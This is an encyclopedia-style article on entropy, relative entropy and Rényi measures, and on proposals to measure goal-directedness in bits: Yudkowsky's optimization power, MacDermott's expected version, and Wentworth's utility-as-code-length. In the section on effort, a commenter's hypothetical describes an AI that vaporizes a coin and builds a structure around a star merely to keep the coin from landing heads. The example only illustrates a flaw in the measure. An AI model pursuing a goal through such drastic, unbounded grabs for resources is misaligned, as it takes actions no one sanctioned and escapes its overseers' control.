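# Entropy-based measures of goal-directedness and optimization power

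## Entropy, relative entropy and what makes information measures a family

Entropy-based measures of goal-directedness and optimization power measure, in bits or nats, how strongly a system steers the world or how well a goal explains its behaviour. A thermostat, a chess program and a person packing a suitcase all steer the world in the sense that they make some states more likely than they would otherwise be. People who study the theory of agents have proposed several measures of this effect. The units come from information theory, which began with Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), a study of how much a telegraph line or radio link can carry. Theorems closely connect information theory's own measures, which are the standard of comparison for the newer ones. It is much less clear whether the measures of steering are connected in a similar way.

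In a simple example, a machine pushes a ball around until the ball comes to rest in one of eight numbered boxes. An outcome is a possible resulting state of the world, here the box that ends up holding the ball. The default distribution gives the probability of each outcome if the machine were absent or acted at random; in this example, it is 1/8 for every box. (Absence and random action can differ, since a ball that nobody pushes may simply stay where it is.) A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better, such as box 8 above box 7, without specifying how much better one is than another. A utility function adds this information by assigning each outcome a score. Only the proportions between the differences in score matter, so the scores 0, 1, 2 and the scores 5, 8, 11 express the same utility function. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation,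 such as "when the ball is left of box 8, push right with probability 0.9".

### From surprise to channel capacity

The surprisal of an event with probability p is log(1/p). Logarithms to base 2 give bits and natural logarithms give nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits. When a fair coin lands heads, the surprisal is 1 bit. For a coin that lands heads with probability 0.8, heads has a surprisal of 0.32 bits and tails 2.32 bits. If a ball is equally likely to be in any of eight boxes, finding it in a particular box has a surprisal of 3 bits, which is also the number of yes-or-no questions needed to locate it. The logarithm makes the surprisals of independent events add. For example, two fair coins both land heads with probability 1/4, which gives a surprisal of 1 + 1 = 2 bits.

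Entropy is the average surprisal,

H(p) = Σ p(x) log(1/p(x)).

The fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and the eight boxes have 3 bits. The 0.8 coin averages 0.72 bits, because tails is surprising but rare. With n possible outcomes, entropy ranges from zero, when one outcome is certain, to log n, when all are equally likely. Entropy also limits how short a code can be on average. *Entropy and diversity* (Leinster, 2020) gives the example of an alphabet of four letters with frequencies 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The code words 0, 10, 110 and 111 use an average of 1.75 bits per letter, which is exactly the entropy. No code in which every word is recognizable as soon as it ends can use fewer.

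Relative entropy compares two distributions,

KL(q||p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)).

It is never negative, and it is zero only when q and p are the same. The 0.8 coin departs from a fair coin by 0.28 bits. If the machine always leaves the ball in box 8, its distribution lies 3 bits from the uniform default; if it leaves the ball in box 7 or box 8 with equal chances, 2 bits. Leinster explains the quantity as a penalty: it counts the extra bits per symbol that a sender spends by using a code built for p on symbols that really follow q. The penalty depends on direction. A fair coin departs from the 0.8 coin by 0.32 bits, and the difference between the two directions can be enormous. In one of Leinster's examples a symbol has probability 1/2 in one language and 2^(−1000) in another. Coding the first language with the second one's code wastes at least 499 bits per symbol, while the opposite mistake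 costs less than one. If q allows an outcome that p rules out, the relative entropy is infinite. (Shannon himself used the phrase "relative entropy" for something else, the ratio of a source's entropy to its maximum.)

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another. Suppose a fair coin falls out of sight and a witness reports it correctly with probability 0.8. The report reduces the coin's entropy from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, so the mutual information between coin and report is 0.28 bits. If a ball is equally likely to be in any of eight boxes, its location has 3 bits of entropy, and a witness who reveals only whether it is in boxes 1–4 or 5–8 supplies 1 of them.

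Channel capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output that any choice of input probabilities can achieve. The fallible witness, treated as a channel, conveys 0.28 bits when the input is a fair coin and only 0.18 when it is the 0.8 coin. The fair coin is the best input, so the capacity is 0.28 bits per use. A dial with eight settings, each producing a distinct result, has a capacity of 3 bits. Shannon's example is a teletype with 32 symbols, which can carry up to 5 bits per symbol, though how much it actually carries depends on the source.

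### The maximum entropy principle

Often we know the average of some quantity but little else about its distribution. In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, Jaynes (1957) proposed choosing the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that fit what is known, because it is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". If there is already a default distribution p, the corresponding rule is to choose, among the distributions that fit, the one with the smallest relative entropy from p.

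If the constraint fixes the average of a utility function u at some attainable value c, short of the extremes, the solution has an exponential form:

q(x) = p(x) e^(βu(x)) / Z.

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one, and β takes the value at which the average comes out at c. A uniform p gives the plain maximum entropy case. The proof needs only the fact that relative entropy is never negative. Let r be any distribution with the same average c. Writing out the definition in nats gives

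KL(r||q) = KL(r||p) − βc + log Z.

The last two terms are the same for every such r, so minimizing KL(r||p) is equivalent to minimizing KL(r||q). The minimum is at r = q, where KL(r||q) is zero.

If box 8 has a utility of 1, the other boxes have a utility of 0, and the average utility must be 1/2, the principle assigns probability 1/2 to box 8 and 1/14 to each of the other seven, with β = ln 7 ≈ 1.95 and an entropy of 2.40 bits. Splitting the probability evenly between box 8 and box 1 would also meet the requirement, with an entropy of 1 bit, but it would favor box 1 over boxes 2 to 7 for no stated reason. The formula gives the default at β = 0 and concentrates probability on the best outcomes as β grows.

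Jaynes's motive is a matter of judgement, but a theorem also supports it. Csiszár (2008), in *Axiomatic Characterizations of Information Measures*, lists requirements one might place on any rule for revising a default under constraints of this kind. One is that the revised probabilities within a group of outcomes depend only on the constraints and defaults for that group. Only the rule that minimizes relative entropy meets all the requirements.

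### Conversions, a chain rule and an inequality

The figure 0.28 has now turned up three times: for the biased coin's departure from a fair one, for the witness's report, and for the capacity of the witness as a channel. This is no coincidence, because all three are relative entropies. For any distribution q on n outcomes,

H(q) = log n − KL(q||uniform),

so entropy is the distance short of complete evenness, subtracted from its maximum. Mutual information is the relative entropy of the joint distribution of two variables from the distribution they would have if each kept its own probabilities but they were independent. Capacity fits in as well. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, discuss its equality with a minimax quantity: for each candidate reference distribution, take the largest relative entropy of any of the channel's output distributions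 from that reference; the smallest value this worst case can have, over all candidates, is the capacity. The witness produces either 0.8/0.2 or 0.2/0.8, the best reference is the fair coin, and each of the two departs from it by 0.28 bits. Relative entropy is the more basic notion in another way too, since, as Leinster points out, it extends easily to continuous spaces and plain entropy does not.

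By the chain rule, the entropy of two variables together is the entropy of the first plus the average entropy that remains in the second once the first is known. In Leinster's example, someone tosses a coin, then rolls a die or draws one of 52 cards depending on how the coin lands. The result has an entropy of 1 + ½ log₂ 6 + ½ log₂ 52, about 5.14 bits. Relative entropy obeys the same kind of rule, with the weights taken from q. When the machine always reaches box 8, choosing the correct half of the row accounts for 1 of its 3 bits, and choosing the box within that half accounts for the other 2. For independent variables, the rule reduces to addition.

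By the data-processing inequality, passing two distributions through the same procedure, random or not, never increases the relative entropy between them. If the fallible witness reports on the 0.8 coin and on a fair coin, the relative entropy between the reports is only 0.10 bits, compared with 0.28 between the coins. It follows that if Z depends on X only through Y, Z shares no more information with X than Y does. To prove this, apply the step from Y to Z to both the true joint distribution of X and Y and its independent version. The relative entropy between the two, which is the mutual information, cannot increase.

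### The Rényi entropies

In 1961 the Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi widened the circle. Rényi, in *On Measures of Entropy and Information*, studied the quantities

H_α(p) = (1/(1 − α)) log Σ p(x)^α,

one for each positive order α other than 1. As α tends to 1 they tend to Shannon's entropy. The limits at zero and infinity are useful too: order 0 counts the possible outcomes and takes the logarithm, and order infinity keeps only the surprisal of the likeliest outcome.

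| Entropy in bits | Order 0 | Order 1 (Shannon) | Order 2 | Order infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin with probability 0.8 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Eight equally likely boxes | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Rényi entropies of every order are equal on a uniform distribution. On an uneven one they differ, and higher orders give more weight to the common outcomes. Relative entropy has its own Rényi versions, the Rényi divergences, and van Erven and Harremoës show that these all add over independent parts and obey the data-processing inequality. The divergences of q from a default p are also equal at every order in one important case, when q is p restricted to some set A of outcomes and rescaled. The ratio q/p is then constant on A, equal to 1 divided by the default probability of A, so every way of averaging it gives the same divergence, log(1/p(A)). For example, a ball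 equally likely to lie in box 7 or box 8 is 2 bits from the default at every order.

The measures in this family do not share every property. Shannon entropy is subadditive, which means that the joint entropy of two variables is never greater than the sum of their separate entropies. Csiszár notes that the Rényi entropies lack this property except at orders 0 and 1, so the joint entropy of two dependent variables can exceed that sum.

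### Axioms, and what they are worth

Shannon required a measure of uncertainty to change continuously with the probabilities and, when outcomes are equally likely, to increase with their number. He also required that if a choice is broken down into two successive choices, the original uncertainty should equal the weighted sum of the uncertainties of the parts. For example, a choice among outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 is equivalent to a fair coin toss followed, half the time, by a choice with odds of 2 to 1. Only −K Σ p log p meets all three conditions, where K is a positive constant that sets the unit.

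A later theorem of Dmitry Faddeev needs only continuity and the chain rule, and allows the constant to take either sign. The proof, which Leinster gives in full, starts with equally likely outcomes. The chain rule makes the value for mn such outcomes the sum of the values for m and for n, and with continuity this forces the value for n outcomes to be a constant times log n. In the earlier example with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, splitting the outcomes into three, two and one equal parts gives six equally likely outcomes. Their value is already known, so the chain rule determines the original value. The same argument works for all rational probabilities, and continuity extends the result to irrational ones.

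The chain rule is the main condition that separates Shannon entropy from the rest of the family. Rényi observed that if one asks only for additivity over independent parts, all of his entropies qualify. Similarly, for comparisons of two distributions, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019), in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, prove that every additive divergence that obeys the data-processing inequality is an integral of Rényi divergences, in effect a weighted mixture of them. Balsubramani (2026), in *All you need is log*, extends the argument to several distributions at once and explains why a logarithm is unavoidable. The probabilities of n independent repetitions multiply together, but the measure must be n times as large, and only a logarithm turns products into sums. Singling out relative entropy requires its chain rule and some mild conditions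 as well.

In Shannon's view, such theorems count for less than their number suggests. He called his own "in no way necessary" to the theory and expected the real justification to come from the consequences of the definitions. Csiszár agreed half a century later, and could name only one case in which the axiomatic approach had produced a new measure of practical interest. The consequences are strong. By the source coding theorem, entropy is the number of bits per symbol that the best code needs on long messages. For relative entropy, *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) cites Stein's lemma, which concerns deciding from n independent samples whether they come from q or from p. If the probability of wrongly rejecting q is kept below a fixed level, the lowest achievable probability of wrongly accepting q shrinks at a rate of about 2^(−n·KL(q||p)), with KL in bits.

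### Four tests for a family

Information measures form a family because of the relations just described, not because they share a unit. Minus the base-2 logarithm of any fraction can be given in bits. A water tank that is one-eighth full gets a value of 3 bits this way, though no theorem connects the tank to a code or a channel. The relations suggest four tests for any other group of measures. The first is whether an exact formula gives one quantity from another, as entropy can be obtained from relative entropy. The second is whether inequalities between the measures, or between a measure's values before and after processing, hold in every case and not just in chosen examples. The third is whether a rule builds the value for a whole from the values for its parts. The fourth is whether the measure is singled out by a short list of axioms, or by a task whose best possible performance it gives.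 At least one attempt to measure optimization was meant to imitate Shannon's axioms directly.

A measure can satisfy some of these relations and not others. Csiszár describes the Tsallis entropies, which are familiar from statistical physics. Each can be converted exactly into the Rényi entropy of the same order and back, but the Tsallis entropies are not additive, because the joint entropy of two independent systems includes a product term as well as the sum. Belonging to the family is therefore partly a matter of degree. For each measure of steering, the questions are which of the four relations it has to the other measures, which theorem establishes them, and whether any remain besides the shared unit.

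## Yudkowsky's optimization power: how improbable so good an outcome was

The simplest measure of steering is a surprisal. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, began with a prediction: if we know what a powerful agent prefers, we can expect the world to end up high in its preference ordering, even if we cannot foresee how. The fewer outcomes there are that would have been as good, the more the agent has achieved. Optimization power is therefore

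OP(x) = −log p(outcomes at least as good as x),

where x is the outcome achieved and p is the default distribution. If nothing better is available, p can be a simple count of outcomes divided by their total number.

Suppose the machine with the eight equally likely boxes prefers higher-numbered ones. A ball in box 8 gives 3 bits. Box 7 gives 2 bits, because two boxes are at least as good and their combined default probability is 1/4. Box 5 gives 1 bit, and box 1 gives 0 because every outcome is at least as good as the worst. Each additional bit halves the default probability of doing at least as well. Yudkowsky took the logarithm because the raw probabilities soon become unmanageably small. For example, it would take far more than a trillion random reorderings of a book's letters to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

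The measure counts outcomes of equal rank together. If someone tosses three fair coins and wants as many heads as possible, three heads give 3 bits, but two heads give only 1 bit, because four of the eight possible sequences have at least two heads.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (Matt MacDermott, 2023) uses a default distribution throughout instead of a count. In MacDermott's example, from the discussion below the post, a robot tidies a room that had only a 1/2048 probability of being tidy without it. The robot's optimization power is log₂ 2048 = 11 bits, whereas counting the two possible states, tidy and untidy, would give 1 bit. Counting can also err in the other direction. Another participant imagined a list of outcomes with "the laws of physics continue unbroken" at the top, followed by a vast number of ways in which they might break. Counting these outcomes would give anything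 a very high optimization power, but a sensible default gives zero because the laws of physics would hold anyway.

A single result may be partly luck, so MacDermott defines the power of an action as the expected OP of its possible outcomes. A machine that puts the ball in box 8 half the time and in box 1 otherwise has 1.5 bits, less than the 2 bits of a machine that always reaches box 7. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post had arrived at a similar average by thinking about mechanical puzzle solvers. If a solver leaves an eight-state puzzle in the best state once and in the second-best state twice, its scores are 3, 2 and 2 bits. The total grows with every run, so it is an odd measure of the solver's power. The mean, 7/3 bits, is more sensible, but it may still underrate a solver that reaches the best state 9,999 times in 10,000 if these runs were unusually bad.

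Yudkowsky's own extension to uncertain results instead ranks whole plans by expected utility, if a utility function is available, and measures how improbable it is that a random plan would be at least as good. The default is therefore over plans rather than outcomes. If half of the settings on a machine's dial send the ball to box 8, the best plan has 1 bit of optimization power, although counting boxes gives box 8 3 bits.

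### Entropy relative to a preference ordering

Yudkowsky called optimization power the negentropy (negative entropy) of a system relative to a preference ordering. The name fits when outcomes are equally likely by default. For example, learning only that the ball is in box 7 or box 8 reduces the entropy of its position from 3 bits to 1, and this 2-bit difference is the optimization power. When outcomes are not equally likely by default, relative entropy replaces this difference.

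Yudkowsky used a comparison with physics to explain how outcomes can improve even though total physical entropy does not fall. In his example, a switch in an unknown position determines whether the world survives. Forcing the switch into the right position removes one bit of entropy from it, and by the second law of thermodynamics at least that much entropy has to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. Entropy relative to people's preferences still falls, because they care a great deal about the switch and not at all about the photon. If they cared equally about every detail of the universe, Yudkowsky argued, the second law would make optimization impossible.

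Strictly speaking, however, OP(x) is the surprisal of one event, "an outcome at least this good", while entropy is an average. In the discussion of MacDermott's post, one participant took the obvious next step and averaged OP over the default distribution itself:

H_OP(p) = Σ p(x) OP(x).

The same comment proposed a counterpart for each of Shannon's main quantities. The cross-entropy of an action is the average of OP under the distribution the action produces, which is MacDermott's expected optimization power. Subtracting the action's own H_OP from this gives a relative entropy. The mutual information of two variables X and Y compares the probability of doing at least as well on both with the product of the probabilities of doing at least as well on each.

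The comment did not calculate any values for these definitions, but we can derive them here from a standard theorem, the probability integral transform. Suppose outcomes vary continuously, so that no single rank has a positive probability, and let S(x) be the default probability of an outcome at least as good as x. If we draw X from the default, S(X) is at most 0.1 exactly when X falls in the best tenth of outcomes, which happens with probability 0.1. The same holds for every other fraction, so S(X) is uniform between 0 and 1. The probability that −ln S(X) exceeds t is therefore the probability that S(X) is below e^(−t), which is e^(−t), so −ln S(X) has an exponential distribution with mean 1. H_OP is therefore 1 nat, or 1.44 bits, for every continuous default and every preference ordering.

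An entropy that always has the same value cannot measure how spread out a distribution is. H_OP varies somewhat when outcomes are discrete, but it still doesn't measure spread properly. For eight equally likely boxes, H_OP is the average of log₂(8/k) for k from 1 to 8, which is about 1.09 bits. As the number of equally likely outcomes grows, Shannon's entropy increases without limit, while H_OP approaches 1.44 bits. H_OP can never exceed that value, because jumps and ties in the ranking only make S(X) larger.

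| Default distribution | H_OP, bits | Shannon entropy, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.50 | 1 |
| Eight equally likely outcomes | 1.09 | 3 |
| A million equally likely outcomes | 1.44 | 19.93 |
| 0.8 coin, likelier side preferred | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 coin, rarer side preferred | 0.46 | 0.72 |

As the last two rows show, H_OP of an uneven coin also depends on which side someone prefers.

The same problem affects the other counterparts. In the continuous case, an action's own H_OP is always 1 nat, so the proposed relative entropy is just the expected optimization power minus 1 nat. If an action restricts the result to the best half of outcomes and leaves the odds within that half unchanged, the formula gives exactly 1 bit. It gives −1 bit if the action restricts the result to the worst half instead, while true relative entropy is 1 bit in both cases. The minus sign is arguably an advantage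 in a measure of optimization, because it distinguishes improvement from damage, but it means that theorems about relative entropy do not carry over. The proposed mutual information has a more serious problem, because it can be zero or negative even when two variables are completely dependent. For a fair coin and a second coin that always shows the opposite face, with heads preferred on both, Shannon's mutual information is 1 bit, but the proposed formula gives 0. For two variables with three equally likely values in reversed order, it gives −0.14 bits.

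Gains in optimization power add up along a path, because the power gained in moving from one outcome to another is the difference between their OP values. Moving from box 1 to box 5 gains 1 bit, from box 5 to box 7 another, and from box 7 to box 8 a third. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post observed that optimization power also adds over independent systems. This is true if "at least as good" means at least as good in each system, since the default probabilities then multiply. It can fail if a single ordering ranks the combined results. Suppose two machines each leave a ball in box 7 of their own row, and only the sum of the two box numbers matters. Of the 64 combinations, six have a sum of 14 or more, so the joint power is 3.4 bits instead of 4. *Optimisation Measures* (2023), a follow-up to MacDermott's post, reports further evidence against a theory of optimization modelled on Shannon's.

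### Evidence for an optimizer

Yudkowsky also read the number as a measure of evidence for optimization. It measures how surprising the outcome would be without an optimization process, so a high value should make us suspect one. The main difficulty is that we rarely know the preference ordering in advance. After 30 coin tosses, for example, any sequence has 30 bits of optimization power relative to an ordering that ranks it first.

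Yudkowsky's answer uses message length. To suppose that a mind is at work, we must state what it wants and how powerful it is, and this is justified only if the statement shortens the description of what we observe by more than its own length. Naming one particular sequence of 30 coin tosses as the goal takes about 30 bits and saves 30, so nothing is gained. If the same sequence then came up again, one description of the goal would cover both runs, and the total message would be shorter. Even so, there may be a shorter description that does not mention goals. For a coin that always lands heads, "it always lands heads" describes the tosses without supposing that the coin wants anything. Talk of goals is most useful when we can predict a narrow result but not the steps to it. A visitor to a strange city may not know which way a friend will turn at each intersection but still be confident that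 they will reach the airport.

One commenter on the post compared the measure to a p-value, which is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Bayesian evidence for an optimizer depends instead on the probability of the actual result with an optimizer, divided by its probability without one. If we knew that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result would be evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone does that well only once in 1,024 tries. The commenter guessed that the two ideas might agree if an optimizer were equally likely to exert any number of bits.

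That guess is nearly right, as the exponential distribution shows. Without an optimizer, the probability density at b bits is 2^(−b) ln 2 per bit. If an optimizer is equally likely to produce anything from 0 to 100 bits, its density is 1/100 throughout. At 10 bits, the ratio is about 15 to 1 in favor of an optimizer, which is 3.9 bits of evidence. Each further bit of optimization power doubles the ratio and so adds one bit of evidence. The evidence stays about 6 bits below the optimization power because we don't know how strong the optimizer would be. Under other assumptions, this difference is not constant. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) dismisses the evidential reading altogether as ordinary Bayesian inference applied to a vague phenomenon, and of no help in, for example, judging the pace of AI development.

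### What would have happened otherwise

Every value of OP depends on the default distribution, and it is not obvious where that distribution should come from. Abram Demski (2023), in *Meaning & Agency*, returns to the drive to the airport. The measure compares the friend with a driver who turns at random, but the visitor does not expect a random drive. The visitor cannot predict the turns but believes the car will get to the airport whichever way it goes, because the friend is competent and is heading there. Measured against those beliefs, an arrival on time is no surprise and the friend has almost no optimization power. To get the intended answer, the visitor has to forget that the friend is an agent while keeping every other belief fixed. Demski doubts that there is a general procedure for doing this without first identifying the agent. If there is none, the measure can only be used to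 check agents that we have already found.

A reply in the discussion of *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* (2022) makes a similar point. If we are unsure whether an optimizer is present, our beliefs already include a distribution for the case where it is absent. But if we define an optimizing system by how surprising its results are, it no longer counts as one once we know it is there.

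A critic raised a version of this objection to MacDermott's example of the tidying robot, arguing that if probabilities express ignorance, optimization power should shrink as we learn more about the world, and someone who knew everything would see no optimizers at all. MacDermott replied that the bits measure the distance between what happened and what would have happened without the robot, not ignorance about the robot. Learning more can increase the number. An observer who becomes surer that the room would have stayed untidy, and lowers the default probability of a tidy room from 1/2048 to 1/4096, will credit the robot with 12 bits instead of 11. Anyone uncomfortable with imaginary worlds can run a controlled experiment by setting up a messy room with the robot in it, recording the result, and then setting up the room in the same way without the robot.

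This is a good answer for robots and rooms, because the experimenter can remove the robot. It does not answer Demski's question of how to draw the line around an agent when nobody has yet identified one. Estimating a probability of 1/2048 would also require many thousands of rooms without robots, and if none became tidy, the observed frequency would be zero and the calculated power infinite. MacDermott assumes that no probability is zero, so in practice very high values will rest on someone's model of the world rather than a count of trials.

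The default can also be something other than random behavior. Yudkowsky noted that people tend to use their own competence as the default. A solution that occurs to them at once does not seem improbable, even if a chimpanzee would find it very hard to reach. This is one reason people could look at the programs of 2008 and see no progress in AI, even though those programs had a great deal of optimization power when measured against random noise.

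### Effort and resources

Readers complained more often about the measure ignoring difficulty than about the default, though the default is the harder philosophical problem. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared two tasks that each call for 10 million binary digits. In the first, no two neighboring digits may differ. Only two sequences qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. In the second, the digits must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Success counts as fewer bits because many more sequences qualify, yet this task takes real skill, while a few lines of code solve the first. The comments on *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) include a similar example. Finding the number that must be added to 17 to make 40 is easy, while finding values that make a long logical formula true can be extremely hard. Yet the two problems can be set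 up so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, which gives their solutions equal optimization power.

Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because a person sees the short program at a glance. For someone who could only submit random sequences and be told "right" or "wrong", the constant sequence would be the harder one to find. What people find impressive depends on how human minds narrow a search, and Yudkowsky wanted to build the complicated notion of impressiveness out of a simpler one. The reply explains why the measure leaves out difficulty, but it also concedes the commenter's point that a score of 9,999,999 bits is almost no evidence of the ability of the system that achieved it.

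The reverse happens in another commenter's example, where an AI wants only to prevent a particular coin from landing heads at the next toss. It vaporizes the coin, then builds a vast structure around a star to supply energy for its efforts to make sure the coin is gone. Its optimization power is slightly less than 1 bit, because the coin had about a 50% chance of not landing heads anyway. The AI's preference ordering has only two ranks, so no amount of activity can raise its optimization power above that figure.

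Several people proposed including time or resources in the measure. A reader of a 2012 rerun of the post asked whether it should be a rate in bits per second. Someone objected that a rate would be proportional to clock speed, and that a desk calculator does not become intelligent by running a billion times faster. Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, still reserves "optimization power" for a rate in its glossary *Optimization*, by analogy with power in physics, and uses "bits" for the total. In the comments on *How to measure optimisation power*, a critic complained that exhaustive search, which tries every possibility in turn, would get the highest possible score. A defender replied that it would do so only if it had time to finish. The measure applies to what a whole system, hardware and deadline included, brings about, and a machine that will be smashed in a year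 has no power if it is still searching when the year ends. That seems right for a particular machine, but it means that an algorithm has no optimization power of its own. Yudkowsky distinguished intelligence from optimization power, defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", in which the resources spent and the range of tasks both matter.

### Orderings or utilities

Because OP uses only a preference ordering, it ignores how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three equally likely outcomes always has 0.58 bits, whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. MacDermott thinks it should count for more when it is almost as good as the best. *How to measure optimisation power* similarly argues that an AI is nothing to fear if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than a human's but only slightly better.

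A commenter there considered this a strength of the measure, because how little a huge search gains depends on the problem. Suppose solutions have values between 0 and 1 and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit of optimization is then enough to reach 0.99, and a hundred more bits can add at most 0.01. This is a fair defence of the number as a measure of selection, but measuring benefit or harm also requires knowing how value is spread across the outcomes.

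Alex Altair, who has developed Yudkowsky's measure further, defends orderings on more general grounds. In Altair's view, optimization is the movement of a system's state up an ordering. This includes a ball rolling to the bottom of a crater, natural selection, and gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their numbers to reduce the error. None of these processes has to weigh a small chance of something excellent against a large chance of something good. Agents do, so they need utilities. Suppose five outcomes rank from A, the worst, to E, the best. An agent choosing between a 30% chance of B with a 70% chance of D, and a 40% chance of A with a 60% chance of E, cannot decide by rank alone. It has to know how much better E is than D, and how much worse A is than B. Altair therefore thinks utilities belong in a theory of agency and are not needed in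 a theory of optimization.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), a reply to Altair, argues that almost everything of interest is uncertain in practice, so comparing two optimizers requires comparing lotteries like these. An ordering of outcomes is not enough to compare them. One could treat the bits as values and average them, as MacDermott's expected optimization power does, but then optimization becomes maximizing a numerical reward, which the ordering was meant to avoid.

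In Altair's own example, changing the default distribution reverses which lottery scores higher. If the five outcomes are equally likely by default, the first lottery has an expected optimization power of 1.02 bits and the second 1.39, so the second is better. If A instead has a default probability of 90% and each of the others 2.5%, the first lottery has 4.02 bits and the second 3.19, so the first is better, even though the lotteries and the preference ordering are the same. Averaging bits therefore amounts to using a utility function after all, with distances between outcomes that come from the default distribution rather than from anyone's preferences. Altair's position avoids this problem when each system leads to one definite outcome, which is the setting Altair has mostly worked in, but not when outcomes are uncertain.

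## Bits of optimization from a utility function

An agent that faces uncertain outcomes needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, so several people have tried to use utility functions to measure optimization in bits. This is difficult because utilities have no natural unit or zero, so a measure can easily depend on arbitrary choices of scale and zero point.

### Expected utility as a code length

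John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, turned utility functions into codes. The best code for a source gives the shortest code words to the most likely outcomes. If a code is designed for a world in which good outcomes are likely, whether or not the real world is like that, good outcomes have short code words, so improving the world shortens its description. In Wentworth's example of building a house, the code is designed for worlds that contain a house, so a pile of lumber takes more bits to describe than the finished building.

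Let u be a utility function over a finite set of outcomes, and let q be the distribution of outcomes that an action produces. We give each outcome a probability proportional to 2^u, find the length of its code word, and take the average:

m(x) = 2^(u(x)) / Z

length(x) = log₂(1/m(x)) = log₂ Z − u(x)

average length under q = log₂ Z − E_q[u]

Z is the sum of 2^u over all outcomes, and E_q[u] is the expected utility under q. Since log₂ Z is the same for every action, the action with the highest expected utility also has the shortest average description.

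For example, suppose a ball can land in one of four boxes with utilities 2, 1, 0 and 0. The powers of two are 4, 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 8, so m gives the boxes probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The best code words are 0, 10, 110 and 111, and the length of each is 3 minus the utility of its box. If a machine drops the ball at random, the expected utility is 0.75 and encoding the result takes 2.25 bits on average. If a machine always fills the best box, the utility is 2 and encoding the result takes 1 bit.

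The code gives shorter codewords to worlds with higher utility, whether or not those worlds are simple. One reader of the post gave the example of wanting a wall with as many cubbyholes as possible, to keep pigeons in. There are more ways to arrange many holes than few, so such a wall seems to need a long description. Wentworth answered that the right code for this goal gives smooth walls even longer codewords.

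The average length is the sum of an entropy and a relative entropy:

E_q[log₂(1/m)] = H(q) + KL(q||m).

(Wentworth's post swaps q and m in the last term, a slip that a reader pointed out.) The random machine's 2.25 bits consist of 2 bits of entropy and 0.25 bits of relative entropy. For the machine that always fills the best box, the two terms are 0 and 1. A third machine that imitated m exactly would have zero relative entropy but 1.75 bits of entropy, so it would do worse than the machine that always fills the best box. An optimizer that can produce any distribution therefore removes all the entropy instead of making the world resemble m, and the relative entropy only determines which outcome remains.

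When the entropy cannot change, maximizing expected utility is the same as bringing q as close as possible to m. Wentworth showed that we can always describe a problem so that its entropy is fixed, by adding variables. For example, suppose an agent can decide something by tossing a coin or by rolling a die. We can describe a world in which both always happen and the agent only chooses which result to copy. The entropy is then 1 + log₂ 6, about 3.58 bits, whichever the agent chooses.

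Ortega and Braun (2009) had earlier derived the same conversion, starting from probabilities, in *A conversion between utility and information*. They required that more probable events have higher rewards and that rewards add up, so that the reward of coffee and a croissant equals the reward of coffee plus the reward of a croissant given coffee. Only k log P(event), for any positive constant k, meets both requirements. With k = 1 and natural logarithms, if a coin lands heads with probability 0.9, the reward of heads is 2.2 nats higher than that of tails. The neuroscientist Karl Friston also represents preferences as a probability distribution. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, Matt MacDermott noted that one part of Friston's "expected free energy" is exactly the average code length above, while the rest rewards an agent for gaining information.

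If there are infinitely many outcomes, Z can be infinite. A reader objected that somebody who wants paperclips always prefers one more, but no description can be shorter than zero bits. Wentworth responds by setting a maximum number of paperclips and then raising it. If the number runs from 0 to 9 and each paperclip is worth one unit of utility, a world with none takes about 10 bits to describe and a world with 9 takes about 1. If the number runs from 0 to 99, a world with none takes about 100 bits and a world with 99 takes about 1. In both cases, each additional paperclip shortens the description by one bit. With no maximum, every description is infinitely long, but the differences in length are still well defined.

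### Bits without a fixed size

These differences don't measure optimization, because their size depends on the unit of utility. If we double the utilities of the four boxes to 4, 2, 0 and 0, nobody's preferences change. But the random machine now needs 2.96 bits and the machine that fills the best box needs 0.46, so the gap between them grows from 1.25 bits to 2.5. As MacDermott observed, the extra bits that one action has over another are its extra units of expected utility.

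Wentworth's post explicitly allows for this with a constant that multiplies u and can take any positive value. *A conversion between utility and information* has the same constant, and *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) describes it as a conversion factor between utility and information. Shannon's theorem also leaves a positive constant free, but choosing bits or nats fixes it for every source. Each utility function needs its own conversion factor because utility functions have no common unit.

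Wentworth nevertheless argued that compression gives improvements an absolute size, in reply to a reader's example of a world with 2^100 equally likely states, where somebody dislikes a quarter of the states and likes the rest equally. Confining the world to the liked states reduces its entropy by only 0.42 bits, however much is at stake. Wentworth considered this an advantage, because preferences that are so easy to satisfy require little optimization. This is a fair defence of the 0.42 bits, but that figure comes from Yudkowsky's measure, the negative log of the default probability, which is 3/4 here. Under Wentworth's own code, if a liked state is worth α and a disliked one 0, moving from a random state to a liked one saves α/4 bits on average, and α can be any positive number.

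A commenter on MacDermott's earlier post suggested that the behavior of real systems could set the unit of utility. Many systems choose better options more often but don't always choose the best, and their consistency shows how large a difference in utility must be to affect their choices. This sets a scale for such a system, but not for one that always chooses the best option, because it would make the same choices at any scale.

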